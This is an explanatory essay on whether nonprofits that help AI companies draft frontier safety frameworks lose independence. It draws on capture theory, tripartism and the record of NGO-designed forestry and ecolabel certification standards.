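# When Outside Groups Help Write AI Companies' Safety Policies: Influence, Independence and the Record of Certification Schemes

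## What does it mean for an outside group to help write a company's safety policy?

A frontier safety framework is a policy that sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply if it finds any. These risks include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical systems. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

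In co-design, an outside group helps write the rules, with a role that can range from commenting on a draft to voting on the final text. The practice predates AI safety policies. For three decades, environmental and labour groups have written standards with industry for timber, fish, palm oil and factory work, and have then had to decide how hard to criticise the companies certified under those standards. Some of the nonprofits that help AI companies with their safety policies later assess the same companies.

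### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rest on commitments of the form "if the model can do X, then we must do Y". For example, a company might write, "If our model, working alone, can break into a copy of a mid-sized bank's network in more than one attempt out of ten, then we must not offer it to the public until an outside team has tried for two weeks to get around its misuse filters and failed." The "if" clause contains a capability threshold and a test for it, and the "then" clause contains a safeguard and a condition for holding back the release.

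Real thresholds are usually looser. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known biological threats, compared with the tools they had in 2021. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at the next level, "Critical", needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

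OpenAI checks whether a model is near a threshold by running automated tests with warning scores set in advance. It can follow these with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds" set a little below the dangerous level, so that a model does not reach that level unnoticed between assessments. Both companies rely on judgment as well as scores. OpenAI's reviewers weigh all the evidence together, and Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

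The safeguards fall into two broad categories. One protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The other limits what users can do with the model through filters, monitoring and restricted access.

In all three frameworks, people inside the company decide. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group, or act without the group. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another company governing body, when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. Google's framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

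The company can also change the policy, so an outside group that gets a sentence into a framework has no assurance that it will still be there two years later. At Anthropic, the chief executive and scaling officer propose amendments and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. This procedure had produced nine versions by July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The third version separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. OpenAI reserves the right to relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model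 without one, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In the passages that METR reproduces, however, the statute lists topics and leaves developers to describe their own approach to each. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate document for its legal duties and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic (2026) still describes the RSP as voluntary.

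### How a certification scheme works

A certification scheme is a voluntary system in which a body sets a standard, auditors check producers against it, and those that pass may use a label. It involves five roles:

- The standard-setter writes the rules.
- The accreditor decides which auditors are competent to apply them.
- The auditor inspects a forest, fishery or factory and decides whether it passes.
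- The certified company is the producer that passed.
- The label user puts the logo on a product, and may be a furniture maker or supermarket a long way from the forest.

One organisation can hold more than one role. Environmental groups helped to found the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993. *Forest Certification as a Global Civil Society Regulatory Institution* (Meidinger, 2003) describes it as setting standards and accrediting auditors, but leaving the inspection of particular forests to others. An environmental group that helped to write the rules was therefore at least one step removed from deciding whether a company met them.

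In AI, the same company writes the standard, makes the first assessment of its own compliance and is bound by the standard. Nobody accredits the outside testers. Anthropic writes that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside review of the kind it wants, and it treats its own arrangement as an experiment.

Meidinger also distinguishes two kinds of scheme. The first sets performance standards that every certified firm must meet, for example that forestry "shall conserve biological diversity", which national standards then turn into criteria an auditor can check. The second requires a management system, with plans, monitoring and corrective action, but the firm largely sets its own targets. The ISO 14000 environmental standards are the main example. The difference matters for any lesson drawn from forestry because environmental groups put much of their effort into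 the first kind, whereas a frontier safety framework looks more like the second, since each company picks its own thresholds.

### A ladder of involvement

"Helping to write a policy" covers very different relationships. The table orders them roughly by how close the group comes to the company's decisions.

| Rung | What the group gets | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Critic from outside | Freedom to publish anything, on public information only | Free fault-finding, and no endorsement |
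| Commenter on drafts | Sight of the text while it can still change | Early warning of objections, and the right to say it consulted |
| Adviser, paid or unpaid | Regular contact, inside knowledge, perhaps a fee | Expertise it lacks, and some association with the group's name |
| Co-author | Its own wording in the policy | A potential critic who shares responsibility for the text |
| Voting member | Power to pass or block a rule | Rules that outsiders take more seriously |
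| Later assessor | Private evidence, and an audience for its verdict | Assurance to show governments, customers and its own staff |

At the lowest level of involvement, an outside critic works only from the published policy and has no obligations to the company, which doesn't have to reply. For example, when OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks its framework covers, thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the company's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive".

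Commenters and advisers see more but hold no power over the outcome. OpenAI's advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion, which it then considers alongside other evidence. METR writes example frameworks. On its *Published company policies* page, it offers to talk to any laboratory considering a policy and warns readers not to take its index of company policies as an endorsement. The warning is sensible because a company can also gain from an adviser's good reputation.

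No outside group votes on the text of the three frameworks described here, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although members of some certification bodies do vote on standards. Anthropic's Trust comes closest because it has a right to be consulted on amendments, but it is part of the company's own governance.

Assessment comes last, and a group can do it without having worked on the policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risk. For the invented commitment above, a compliance reviewer would check that the outside team got its two weeks, and an adequacy reviewer would assess whether two weeks is long enough.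 A group that had proposed the two weeks could probably do the compliance review well, but in an adequacy review it would be judging its own proposal.

The pool of candidate reviewers makes this a practical worry. Homewood and colleagues consider accounting, consulting, security and law firms, as well as specialist evaluators such as METR, with which at least one of them is affiliated. Anthropic bars reviewing organisations that have a financial interest in it and individual reviewers with close personal ties to its staff, and says that reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue and reputation. It also rules out conflicts of interest in general, but its specific minimum conditions do not mention past help with drafting the policy.

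### Terms that are easy to run together

*Influence* is the difference an outside group makes to a company's rules or actions. Suppose the first draft of the invented commitment had let the company's own staff attack the filters, and a nonprofit then persuaded the company to use an outside team. The change between drafts would be good evidence of influence, but not proof, because the company might have made it anyway. A long list of meetings would be much weaker evidence.

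*Stringency* is how much a standard demands, which depends on its scope, how specific and binding its requirements are, and how hard they are to meet. A reader can judge it from the final text without knowing who wrote it. A more stringent standard isn't necessarily a better one. In 2024 Anthropic replaced some fixed requirements, such as using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities during tests, with more general ones, arguing that specific methods go out of date. That made the policy less specific, and so less stringent in that respect, whether or not the testing improved.

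*Independence* is a group's ability to reach and publish unwelcome conclusions without losing what it needs to operate. The evidence is in the group's budget, contracts and access, which show who pays it, who can veto publication, and what the company could withdraw. An independent group may still rarely reach unwelcome conclusions, for instance because the company has behaved well.

*Capture* is a shift by a rule-maker, adviser or watchdog towards serving the industry's interest instead of the public's. Because capture is a change, showing it takes at least two observations, ideally of how the group judged similar conduct before and after it grew close to the company. Dependence makes capture more likely, but a group that relies on company fees can still serve the public. Capture can also happen to a group with a large endowment if its staff come to see the world as their friends in industry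 do.

*Legitimacy* refers both to the belief that a rule-maker has a right to make rules and, separately, to the justification for that belief. Surveys can show the belief, as can governments' willingness to rely on a policy. The justification depends on who took part, how they decided and what resulted. People might trust a weak policy with a dozen respected names attached more than a demanding one that three executives wrote in private.

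### Two claims to test

The argument over outside help is mainly about two claims that evidence could in principle refute. The first is that companies that get help adopt more protective rules, and follow them more, than they would have alone. It would count against this claim if policies written with help were no stricter than others, or if companies ignored the parts that outsiders added. The second is that a group that helped will criticise the company less often, later or more mildly for the same conduct than it would have if it had stayed away. It would count against this claim if groups that helped criticised their former partners as harshly as other groups did.

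Either claim can be true without the other. If both are true, the practical question is how much loss of scrutiny to accept for a given improvement in the rules.

Both are hard to test because nobody assigns helpers to companies at random. A company that already wants strict rules is more likely to invite outsiders in, and would then get credit for a policy it might have written anyway. The groups it invites may have been mild to begin with, in which case the invitation did not cause their later silence.

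### Why certification, and where the comparison breaks

Certification has a long record with many cases, which AI does not yet have. Researchers can compare standards that NGOs helped to write with rival standards from industry, certified producers with uncertified ones, and groups that joined a scheme with groups that refused. Certification is also similar to AI because private bodies took on rule-making and enforcement that had long been the state's work, and they now do much of that work in AI. Meidinger found that no major forest programme relied mainly on government to make its policy, and that most did not rely on government to enforce it.

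AI differs greatly from the industries covered by certification schemes, though. A forest scheme deals with many producers and can lose one without much damage. Only a few laboratories build the most capable models, so a nonprofit that falls out with one of them may lose much of the access its work requires. This suggests that independence is more at risk in AI than the certification record would predict. But it also means that improving a single clause can matter more.

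A certification label gives both the scheme and the producers something to bargain with. Producers want the label because buyers look for it, and the scheme can withdraw it. AI companies get no consumer label for a good safety framework, so an outside group that helps write one can withdraw only its cooperation and its good opinion.

The science of AI safety is also less settled. Foresters and fisheries scientists have plenty of disputes, but an auditor can measure the uncut strip beside a stream and compare it with the rule. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. A weak clause may therefore reflect honest uncertainty as easily as industry pressure, and readers of the finished policy often won't be able to tell which.

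## Why might influence cost independence?

A company lets an outside group help write its safety policy because the group has something it wants, such as expertise or a good reputation. The group soon needs things from the company too, which the company can withdraw. The group may then find it harder to criticise the company, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

### Co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examines the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency with a mission to raise living standards in a poor region. Local interests were powerful enough to obstruct the TVA, so it brought them into its policy-making. This won it the support it needed to survive, but it had to compromise, and its original goals changed. Selznick used the term co-optation for absorbing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to head off a threat from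 them.

Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives up real power to people strong enough to demand it. In formal co-optation, it gives outsiders a visible role and some of the responsibility but keeps control of the decisions. The TVA gave up real power, so its case is partly one of outsiders getting what they wanted.

Nonprofits that advise AI companies have little bargaining power. Eden and Bear (2010), in *Third sector global environmental governance, space and science*, point out that the NGOs behind forest and fishery certification lack the state's power to coerce and have to rely on persuasion and moral authority. A nonprofit advising an AI company is in the same position. Because it can't block a release, the company has little reason to give it real power but good reason to offer it a visible role, which lets the company benefit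 from the group's moral authority. A group that accepts such a role may give up some independence and get almost no influence in return.

### How a helper might go quiet

Accountants have long dealt with a version of this problem, because companies pay the auditors who check their books. The profession's international code of ethics lists five threats to an accountant's judgment: self-interest, self-review, advocacy (promoting a client's position), familiarity and intimidation. All five could affect a nonprofit that helps write a safety policy. A company's choice of partner and its confidentiality terms could also make a group appear uncritical without changing the group's judgment.

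The most obvious mechanism is probably fear of losing access. A group that tests AI models needs access to them, ideally before release and with the safeguards switched off, and a company can refuse next time without giving a reason. If this fear keeps groups quiet, their criticism should be mildest just before a decision about renewing access and sharper once access has ended. They should also speak more freely about companies that never gave them access. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe a similar mechanism in government, where a regulator may want to serve the public but back off because the industry threatens political or legal retaliation. An AI company may not need to make a threat, since the group can work out that criticism might end its access.

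Money can have the same effect, and researchers have studied this directly in corporate donations to nonprofits. Payment in kind, which is easier to overlook, includes free use of models, computing time and data, credit on a prominent paper, and the prospect of a job. A nonprofit that turns down fees but runs all its experiments on donated computing still depends on the donor. If money matters, groups should be milder about a company that provides a larger share of their resources, and a group with many small funders should be less affected than one with a single large contract. Job prospects affect individuals, so staff who hope to move to a company should be milder about it than colleagues who don't, even in a nonprofit that takes nothing from industry.

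A self-review threat arises when people assess work they helped to produce. It can affect even a volunteer who has never met the company's managers. Someone who wrote a clause has already considered the objections to it and decided they weren't serious, so the same objections look weak a year later. Admitting that the clause is bad also means admitting a mistake. Suppose a nonprofit proposed the two-week test of misuse filters in the invented commitment from earlier, and testers now often break through in the third week. The nonprofit is well placed to notice the problem, but it would also have to explain why it chose two weeks.

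Self-review should make a group lenient about the clauses it wrote, perhaps for years after the relationship ended, though it could still be severe about the rest of the policy. Fear of losing access would make the group lenient about the whole company, but only while the access lasted. A group that publicly welcomed the entire policy at its launch also has a stake in having been right about all of it, beyond its own clauses. This is close to what accountants call an advocacy threat.

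In a mature field, outside standards would help to correct this bias. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. A nonprofit reviewing its own threshold therefore has few settled standards that could prove it wrong.

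Shared social and professional circles are harder to regulate than fees. In a small field, the people who write a policy and the people who assess it are often friends or former colleagues. Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", in which regulators who deal with an industry repeatedly begin to think as it does and may not notice the change. Most people also avoid conflict at work when they can, because it is unpleasant. If these ties matter, a group is likely to be lenient with every company where its staff have friends, including companies it never advised, and cutting off the fees would make little difference.

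If a company chooses partners who were already mild critics, comparing a group's statements before and after the invitation would show no change. The public would still end up with a mild reviewer, but stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the reviewer wouldn't help. Someone other than the company would have to choose the reviewer.

Confidentiality terms can silence a group that is willing to speak. If they are the only constraint, the group should withhold some of what it learns privately but not soften what it writes from public information. In practice, the terms can also limit what it says about public information. For example, an adviser might learn in a private meeting that a company skipped a test, which a careful reader could have guessed from the published report. An outsider could publish that guess, but the adviser may have to keep quiet because it can't easily show that the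 idea came from the report. The public also can't tell whether a silent adviser has nothing to report or isn't allowed to report what it knows.

### What would count as proof

Any of these mechanisms could plausibly explain a nonprofit's silence, but it is much harder to show that one did. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote a letter advising a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney expected that the commission, as it aged, would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the industry captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

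Under one definition, a shift towards the industry's interest counts as capture only if it is consistent or repeated and the industry caused it on purpose. Anyone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that could be proved wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Evidence that a company had a motive or benefited doesn't meet this standard.

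Few complaints about advisers to AI companies would meet the test for capture. If a nonprofit attacked a vague threshold in 2024, advised the company in 2025 and said nothing about an equally vague threshold in 2026, that would be good evidence of a shift, although the group might have changed its mind for sound reasons. Proof of capture would also require evidence of intent, such as an email from the company asking the group to tone down a report, or an access agreement that depended on favourable coverage. If the staff became less critical out of friendship, without pressure from the company, the case would not count as capture, even though the public would lose the same criticism.

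Some critics of certification have claimed outright that business intended to capture it. Eden and Bear quote one, Humphreys, who described certification as "another rule-making arena that business has set out to capture". By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this claim requires evidence of intent, beyond the fact that certification suited some businesses.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases. They think false diagnoses are the more common error, at least for government agencies, and that critics too often use them to argue for abolishing a regulator. But the standard is too demanding for a government deciding whether to rely on a particular reviewer. Accountants' ethics rules restrict some relationships because the threat to an auditor's judgment is serious enough, even without proof that the judgment has slipped. A government could treat nonprofit reviewers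 the same way without accusing any of them of wrongdoing.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. They expect some weak capture to be fairly common. For advisers, this means evidence that a group softened its criticism isn't enough to show that it should have stayed away.

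### The case for getting involved

Insiders know more, so their criticism should be better targeted. *Tripartism* (1991), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, makes a version of this argument and proposes giving public interest groups a formal place in regulation. In its model, a group that can't see whether a company is cooperating or cheating does best to attack it in either case. The company then gains less from behaving well, because it may be attacked regardless, so it cheats more. On this account, some of the hostility of outside groups results from their exclusion.

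Friendly contact can also bring in information that a hostile critic would never get. Braithwaite watched inspectors at work in nursing homes and coal mines, and saw managers take them aside to point out safety problems that head office had refused to pay to fix, hoping the inspectors would insist on repairs. Inspectors who arrived acting tough learned little. But people had reason to confide in the friendly ones partly because those inspectors could still punish, and informants hoped to be on their good side if they did. Company staff may therefore stop confiding in an adviser that never criticises anyone in public.

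An insider's criticism may also be more credible. Suppose, in an invented example, that 40% of policies are bad. One group condemns every bad policy and 90% of the good ones, while another condemns only 30% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. A condemnation from the harsh group raises the chance that a policy is bad from 40% to only about 43%, while one from the restrained group raises it to about 91%. The restrained group stays silent about most bad policies, but a government with time to investigate only one complaint would do better to choose one from that group.

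Reiss (2012), writing in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, argues that industry can help regulators avoid harmful side effects they would not have foreseen. Reiss also argues that calling a close relationship capture doesn't settle whether it serves the public, which is an empirical question.

Ayres and Braithwaite go further and argue that some capture is good for the public. They borrow an example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which a regulator and a factory each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, the factory spends $2 million on an inventive process that removes 100 tons of sulphur a year. The regulator could then take advantage by also demanding the legally required scrubber, which would remove 125 tons but cost the factory $4 million. A factory that expects this will do only what the letter of the law requires, and the result is 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million.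 A regulator that gives some weight to the factory's costs is less tempted to demand the scrubber, so cooperating is safer for the factory.

The same sympathy does harm when the factory cheats. If the regulator stays lenient, the factory spends just $1 million and removes only 50 tons. An adviser's sympathy for an AI company can likewise help or harm. Agreeing to drop a redundant test may be reasonable, and may make the company more willing to run the tests that matter. But keeping quiet when the company skips a test it promised is the kind of sympathy that Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to avoid. An adviser's reaction to broken promises is therefore better evidence of its independence than its general tone.

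A moderate adviser can also gain from having radical critics outside, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. If protesters are calling for a company to shut down, a nonprofit that asks for a longer test looks reasonable, and the company may agree in the hope of weakening the protest. Ayres and Braithwaite describe regulators using outside groups in a similar way. An official who wants to get tough without damaging a working relationship may leak information to a campaign group, then tell the company that the resulting pressure leaves no choice. Radical critics can also hurt moderates by making a company's managers suspicious of anyone who talks about risk. An adviser can benefit from outside pressure only if other groups stay outside to apply it, so it has reason to be glad when some refuse to join in.

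A group that never engages with a company may keep its full independence but change nothing. An adviser can at least strengthen people inside the company who already want stricter rules. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits Selznick's TVA study with inspiring scholars to examine organisations as sites of political struggle between interest groups, and an AI company is surely such a site too. An administrator in Braithwaite's fieldwork welcomed the inspectors for this kind of support: "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." A safety team that has lost an argument with its managers might feel the same about an outside adviser.

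This argument is weaker if a company takes account of critics it has never met. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that firms may protect consumers' interests partly to avoid provoking a consumer group that isn't yet paying attention to them. Outsiders can also affect a company's policy by persuading lawmakers, customers or the company's own staff, although nobody could trace that effect to a meeting or a draft.

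### Keeping a second critic outside

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to gain the benefits of cooperating with companies without being captured by them. Under their proposal, a public interest group would see all the information that the regulator sees, join the negotiations and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. In the simplest version, the state or a council of public interest groups selects the group, which then elects its own representative. Other groups could compete to replace one that had grown too close to the company.

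The protection comes largely from having several groups that can each enforce the rules. A company gains nothing from winning over all but one of them, because the last one can still act. It has to win over the regulator and every group, and the cost rises with each group added. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that some activists could not be won over by any company, so money spent on the others would be wasted. If a company did win over every group, dissatisfied members could leave and found a new one.

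*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a reply to their work, objects that they give too little weight to the subtle and varied ways interest groups exert influence. Shared assumptions, for example, could spread through a whole field without any company paying for each group separately. A dozen nonprofits whose staff trained together and rely on the same few funders may offer much less protection than twelve independent critics.

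AI advisers also lack most of what the proposal would give them. The company usually chooses its adviser and decides what the adviser sees, and the adviser has no right to sue over a broken policy. Someone could found a rival group, but it would need rare technical skills and, for some work, access that only the company can grant. The idea of one group staying outside as a critic while another works with the company can still carry over to AI.

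### An illustrative example

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the outside critic matters. Suppose a company writing its policy alone has a 40% chance of producing a bad one, meaning one that would fail to contain a severe risk. If an outsider has an 80% chance of exposing a bad policy, the chance that the policy is bad and goes unexposed is 40% × 20%, or 8%.

Now suppose the outsider becomes an adviser. Its help cuts the chance of a bad policy to 0.25, but for the reasons above, it has only a 0.3 chance of exposing a bad policy. In the last row of the table, a different outsider, as good as the original, stays outside.

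| Who is watching | Chance that the policy is bad | Chance that a bad policy goes unexposed | Chance of a bad, unexposed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider only | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Adviser only | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| Adviser and a separate outsider | 0.25 | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.035 |

With only the adviser watching, the policy is better on average, but the chance of a hidden failure more than doubles. To bring that chance back down to about 0.08, its level without an adviser, the adviser would have to cut the chance of a bad policy to about 0.114 (0.114 × 0.7 ≈ 0.08), or leave it at 0.25 and expose bad policies with probability 0.68. This break-even point resembles Carpenter and Moss's line between weak and strong capture, with "no adviser" in place of "no regulation". An adviser that cut the chance of a bad policy to 0.10 would be worth having even if it exposed only three bad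 policies in ten.

When a separate outsider remains, the same adviser, just as reluctant to criticise, cuts the chance of a hidden failure by more than half. The trade-off therefore depends mostly on whether the adviser is also the main competent critic. If it is, its influence has to be very large to make up for its silence; otherwise, even modest influence may be worth having.

This conclusion depends on several assumptions. One is that companies fix every bad policy that critics expose, which they may not do. If they fix only half, the chance that a bad policy stays in force is 0.24 with the outsider alone and about 0.21 with the adviser alone. The two do equally well when companies fix about 61% of exposed policies. The case for staying outside is therefore weakest when a company ignores criticism but listens to its adviser.

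The figure in the last row also depends on the adviser and the outsider spotting problems independently. If the adviser exposes only policies that the outsider would have exposed anyway, the figure rises from 0.035 to 0.05, which is still better than having no adviser. A more worrying possibility is that the adviser's drafting help removes only flaws that the outsider would have caught. The share of policies with flaws the outsider can't see would then stay at 0.08 unless the adviser exposed some of them itself.

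Finally, the outsider has to remain good at exposing bad policies. If its chance of exposing one fell from 0.8 to below about 0.54, the public would be worse off than with no adviser. In a field with few qualified people, an adviser could cause a fall that large just by hiring the outsider's best staff.

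## Did NGO co-design make certification standards stricter?

An adviser that becomes less critical may still be worth having if it makes the rules much stricter. Certification offers some evidence on how often that happens, because NGOs helped write some standards while industry groups wrote competing ones. The NGO-backed standards are usually stricter on paper, most clearly in forestry. How much of the difference the NGOs caused is less clear. Strict rules may also have led some companies to choose easier schemes.

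### Who holds the votes

After governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, many leading environmental groups turned to certification, according to *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007). The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) followed in 1993. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, and a motion needs a majority in all three to pass.

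Suppose the environmental members want to double the width of the strip that loggers must leave uncut beside a stream. Even if every environmental and social member agrees, a bare majority of the economic chamber can block the change. The environmental members can likewise block companies that want to halve the strip. NGOs can therefore defend almost anything already in the standard, but to add to it they need about half the votes in a chamber of mostly businesses. The first version of a standard is unusually important because any of the three chambers can block later changes.

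The conservation group WWF and Unilever, then one of the world's largest buyers of frozen fish, founded the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) in 1997. The MSC has no voting members. Its board of trustees makes the final decisions and chooses new trustees. Environmental groups can comment on drafts or sit on an advisory council, but they have no vote to block a weak rule on, for example, accidental catches of seabirds. Eden and Bear treat both councils as examples of governance led by NGOs, though this description fits the MSC's founding better than its voting rules.

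WWF also helped start the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, this time with growers, traders and manufacturers. Growers have four of the 16 seats on its board. Six other groups have two each: processors and traders, manufacturers, retailers, banks and investors, environmental NGOs, and social NGOs. With a quarter of the seats, NGOs can't pass a proposal by themselves, but they can delay one because the board tries to work by consensus. They are weaker in the general assembly, where each full member has one vote and companies greatly outnumber NGOs.

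In some schemes an NGO's vote has very little influence. Greenpeace (2021) complained that more than 90% of the members of ISCC, which certifies biomass, worked in the biomass supply chain and that only four were NGOs. ISCC replied that it had 157 members and placed almost no restrictions on joining. But four out of 157 is less than 3%, so a fifth NGO would gain little influence by joining.

### The forest council and its rivals

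The American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade body, founded the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as an alternative to the FSC that was friendlier to industry. In Europe, forest owners and industry set up what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses national schemes, including the SFI and its Canadian counterpart. Many of these schemes began as management-system standards, with no fixed minimum for performance.

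The FSC's rules are more specific and cover much more than trees. Its US standard requires certified organisations to keep records of disputes, follow a public anti-bribery policy and publish a long-term commitment to the FSC's principles, according to a summary of the standard (FSC, 2026).

Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, compared the FSC's US standard with the SFI's on 48 environmental and social issues between 2008 and 2016. The two schemes together cover about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland. Their notes contrast the rules on several issues:

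| Issue | FSC in the US | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Converting forest to other uses | Not allowed, except in limited areas where it brings clear, lasting conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Companies normally map it for conservation, and on public land may only do restoration work | Companies support conservation programmes but have no duty to identify or restore it |
| Indigenous peoples | Companies need free, prior and informed consent on public and private land | Companies need a written policy that acknowledges a commitment to respect rights |
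| Threatened species | Companies survey for them or assume they are present | Companies have a programme to protect them at known sites |
| Public reporting and consultation | Public and private land | Public land only |
| Wages | Written commitment to follow the law and pay the prevailing wage | Training on wage rules |

The table describes an older version of the SFI standards. The SFI has since issued new ones, which Sierra Club's *The SFI 2022 Forest Certification Standards* (2021) reviews. The SFI had a rule on most of these issues, but it tended to require a policy, a programme or some training where the FSC required a result.

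### Did competition pull standards up or down?

Researchers had given conflicting answers, and Judge-Lord and colleagues argue that this was often because they meant different things by strictness. McDermott, Cashore and Kanowski had earlier made a related criticism in *Setting the Bar* (2009), that most global comparisons of forest policy looked at broad goals and overlooked the specific settings that determine what happens in forests.

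Judge-Lord and colleagues separate three kinds of strictness: scope (which issues the rules cover), prescriptiveness (whether the rules are specific and mandatory) and performance level (how hard they are to meet). A standard that tells companies to "consider water quality" covers the issue but prescribes nothing. One that forbids logging within ten metres of a stream is prescriptive, and extending the distance to thirty metres raises the performance level. A researcher who only counted topics would rate all three versions as equally strict.

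The FSC's US standard and the SFI were very similar in scope, which changed little over the eight years. Both became more prescriptive, but the FSC's standard changed more, which widened the gap between them. The new FSC US standard contained far more requirements than the earlier national template, while the SFI made a series of smaller revisions. The SFI often used language like the FSC's but left out the costlier mandatory thresholds.

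Performance levels were harder to compare, because there is no sensible way to add a limit on the size of clearcuts to a rule about wages. Judge-Lord and colleagues noted that the requirements the FSC added were more likely to cost companies money than those the SFI added. Many of the SFI's additions may have benefited companies. A rule that loggers must have training, for example, might reduce accidents and improve the industry's reputation. *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* treats this as consistent with the idea that industry-backed schemes prefer to become stricter in ways that cost companies less.

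In this case competition did not produce a race to the bottom, at least in the written rules, but it didn't bring the SFI up to the FSC's level either. It is unclear how much competition contributed to the changes. Both schemes began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, and Judge-Lord and colleagues can't tell whether one was reacting to the other or both were responding to something else. Their data also start well after the rivalry began, so they miss any early effect.

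The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that public comparison between forest schemes pushed them to become more rigorous. Others found that schemes instead lowered their criteria to attract companies looking for the cheapest label. Van der Ven (2015), in *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance*, tested for such effects among 123 international ecolabelling organisations and found no clear link between the number of direct competitors a label had and the quality of its procedures. Some crowded sectors, such as fisheries, scored above average, and others, such as tourism, scored below it. But the data come from a single year, so they can't show whether a label improved or declined after a rival arrived.

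An AI company's framework can be strict in the same three ways. A nonprofit might persuade the company to add a new risk to its list, which would widen the scope. A commitment to run a particular test would make the policy more prescriptive, and lowering the score that triggers a warning would raise the performance level. If AI companies behave like the SFI, they will agree most readily to widen the scope, because that burdens them least. Getting a topic mentioned is therefore weak evidence that an adviser has made the policy more protective.

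### Comparisons across many labels

Forestry has only a few large schemes, so other researchers looked for the same pattern across ecolabels in general. In *The institutional design of ecolabels*, Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2020) gathered information on 189 labels from an existing directory and their own survey of label managers, then sorted the labels by sponsor. Their "independent" group covers environmental NGOs and standard-setting bodies with no industry affiliation. The table shows the share of labels that had each rule.

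| Rule | Industry (41 labels) | Government (31) | Independent (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must supply specific performance data | 93% | 90% | 79% |
| The label's sponsor assesses environmental or social impacts | 46% | 71% | 70% |
| Companies must improve over time | 44% | 61% | 62% |
| Third-party audits | 49% | 68% | 64% |
| Third-party certification | 54% | 55% | 68% |
| Corrective action reports | 68% | 65% | 80% |
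| Public assessment or audit reports | 24% | 36% | 38% |

Independent labels were ahead of industry labels on every rule except the supply of performance data. Darnall and colleagues report four of these gaps as significant at the 5% level: impact assessment, improvement over time, third-party audits and third-party certification. The published percentages suggest that the evidence for the gaps on audits and certification is weaker, because with groups of this size, chance alone would produce gaps that large about one time in ten. The evidence for the gap on impact assessment is much stronger.

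The survey also recorded only whether a rule existed, so a label that required companies to cut pollution by 1% and one that required a 50% cut would both count as demanding improvement. Managers answered for their own labels, and those running industry labels were less likely to take part. Darnall and colleagues suspect that the industry labels with the weakest rules are missing from the survey, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured one. They also acknowledge that some independent sponsors may depend on industry money, so classifying a sponsor as "independent" is weak evidence that an NGO had real control.

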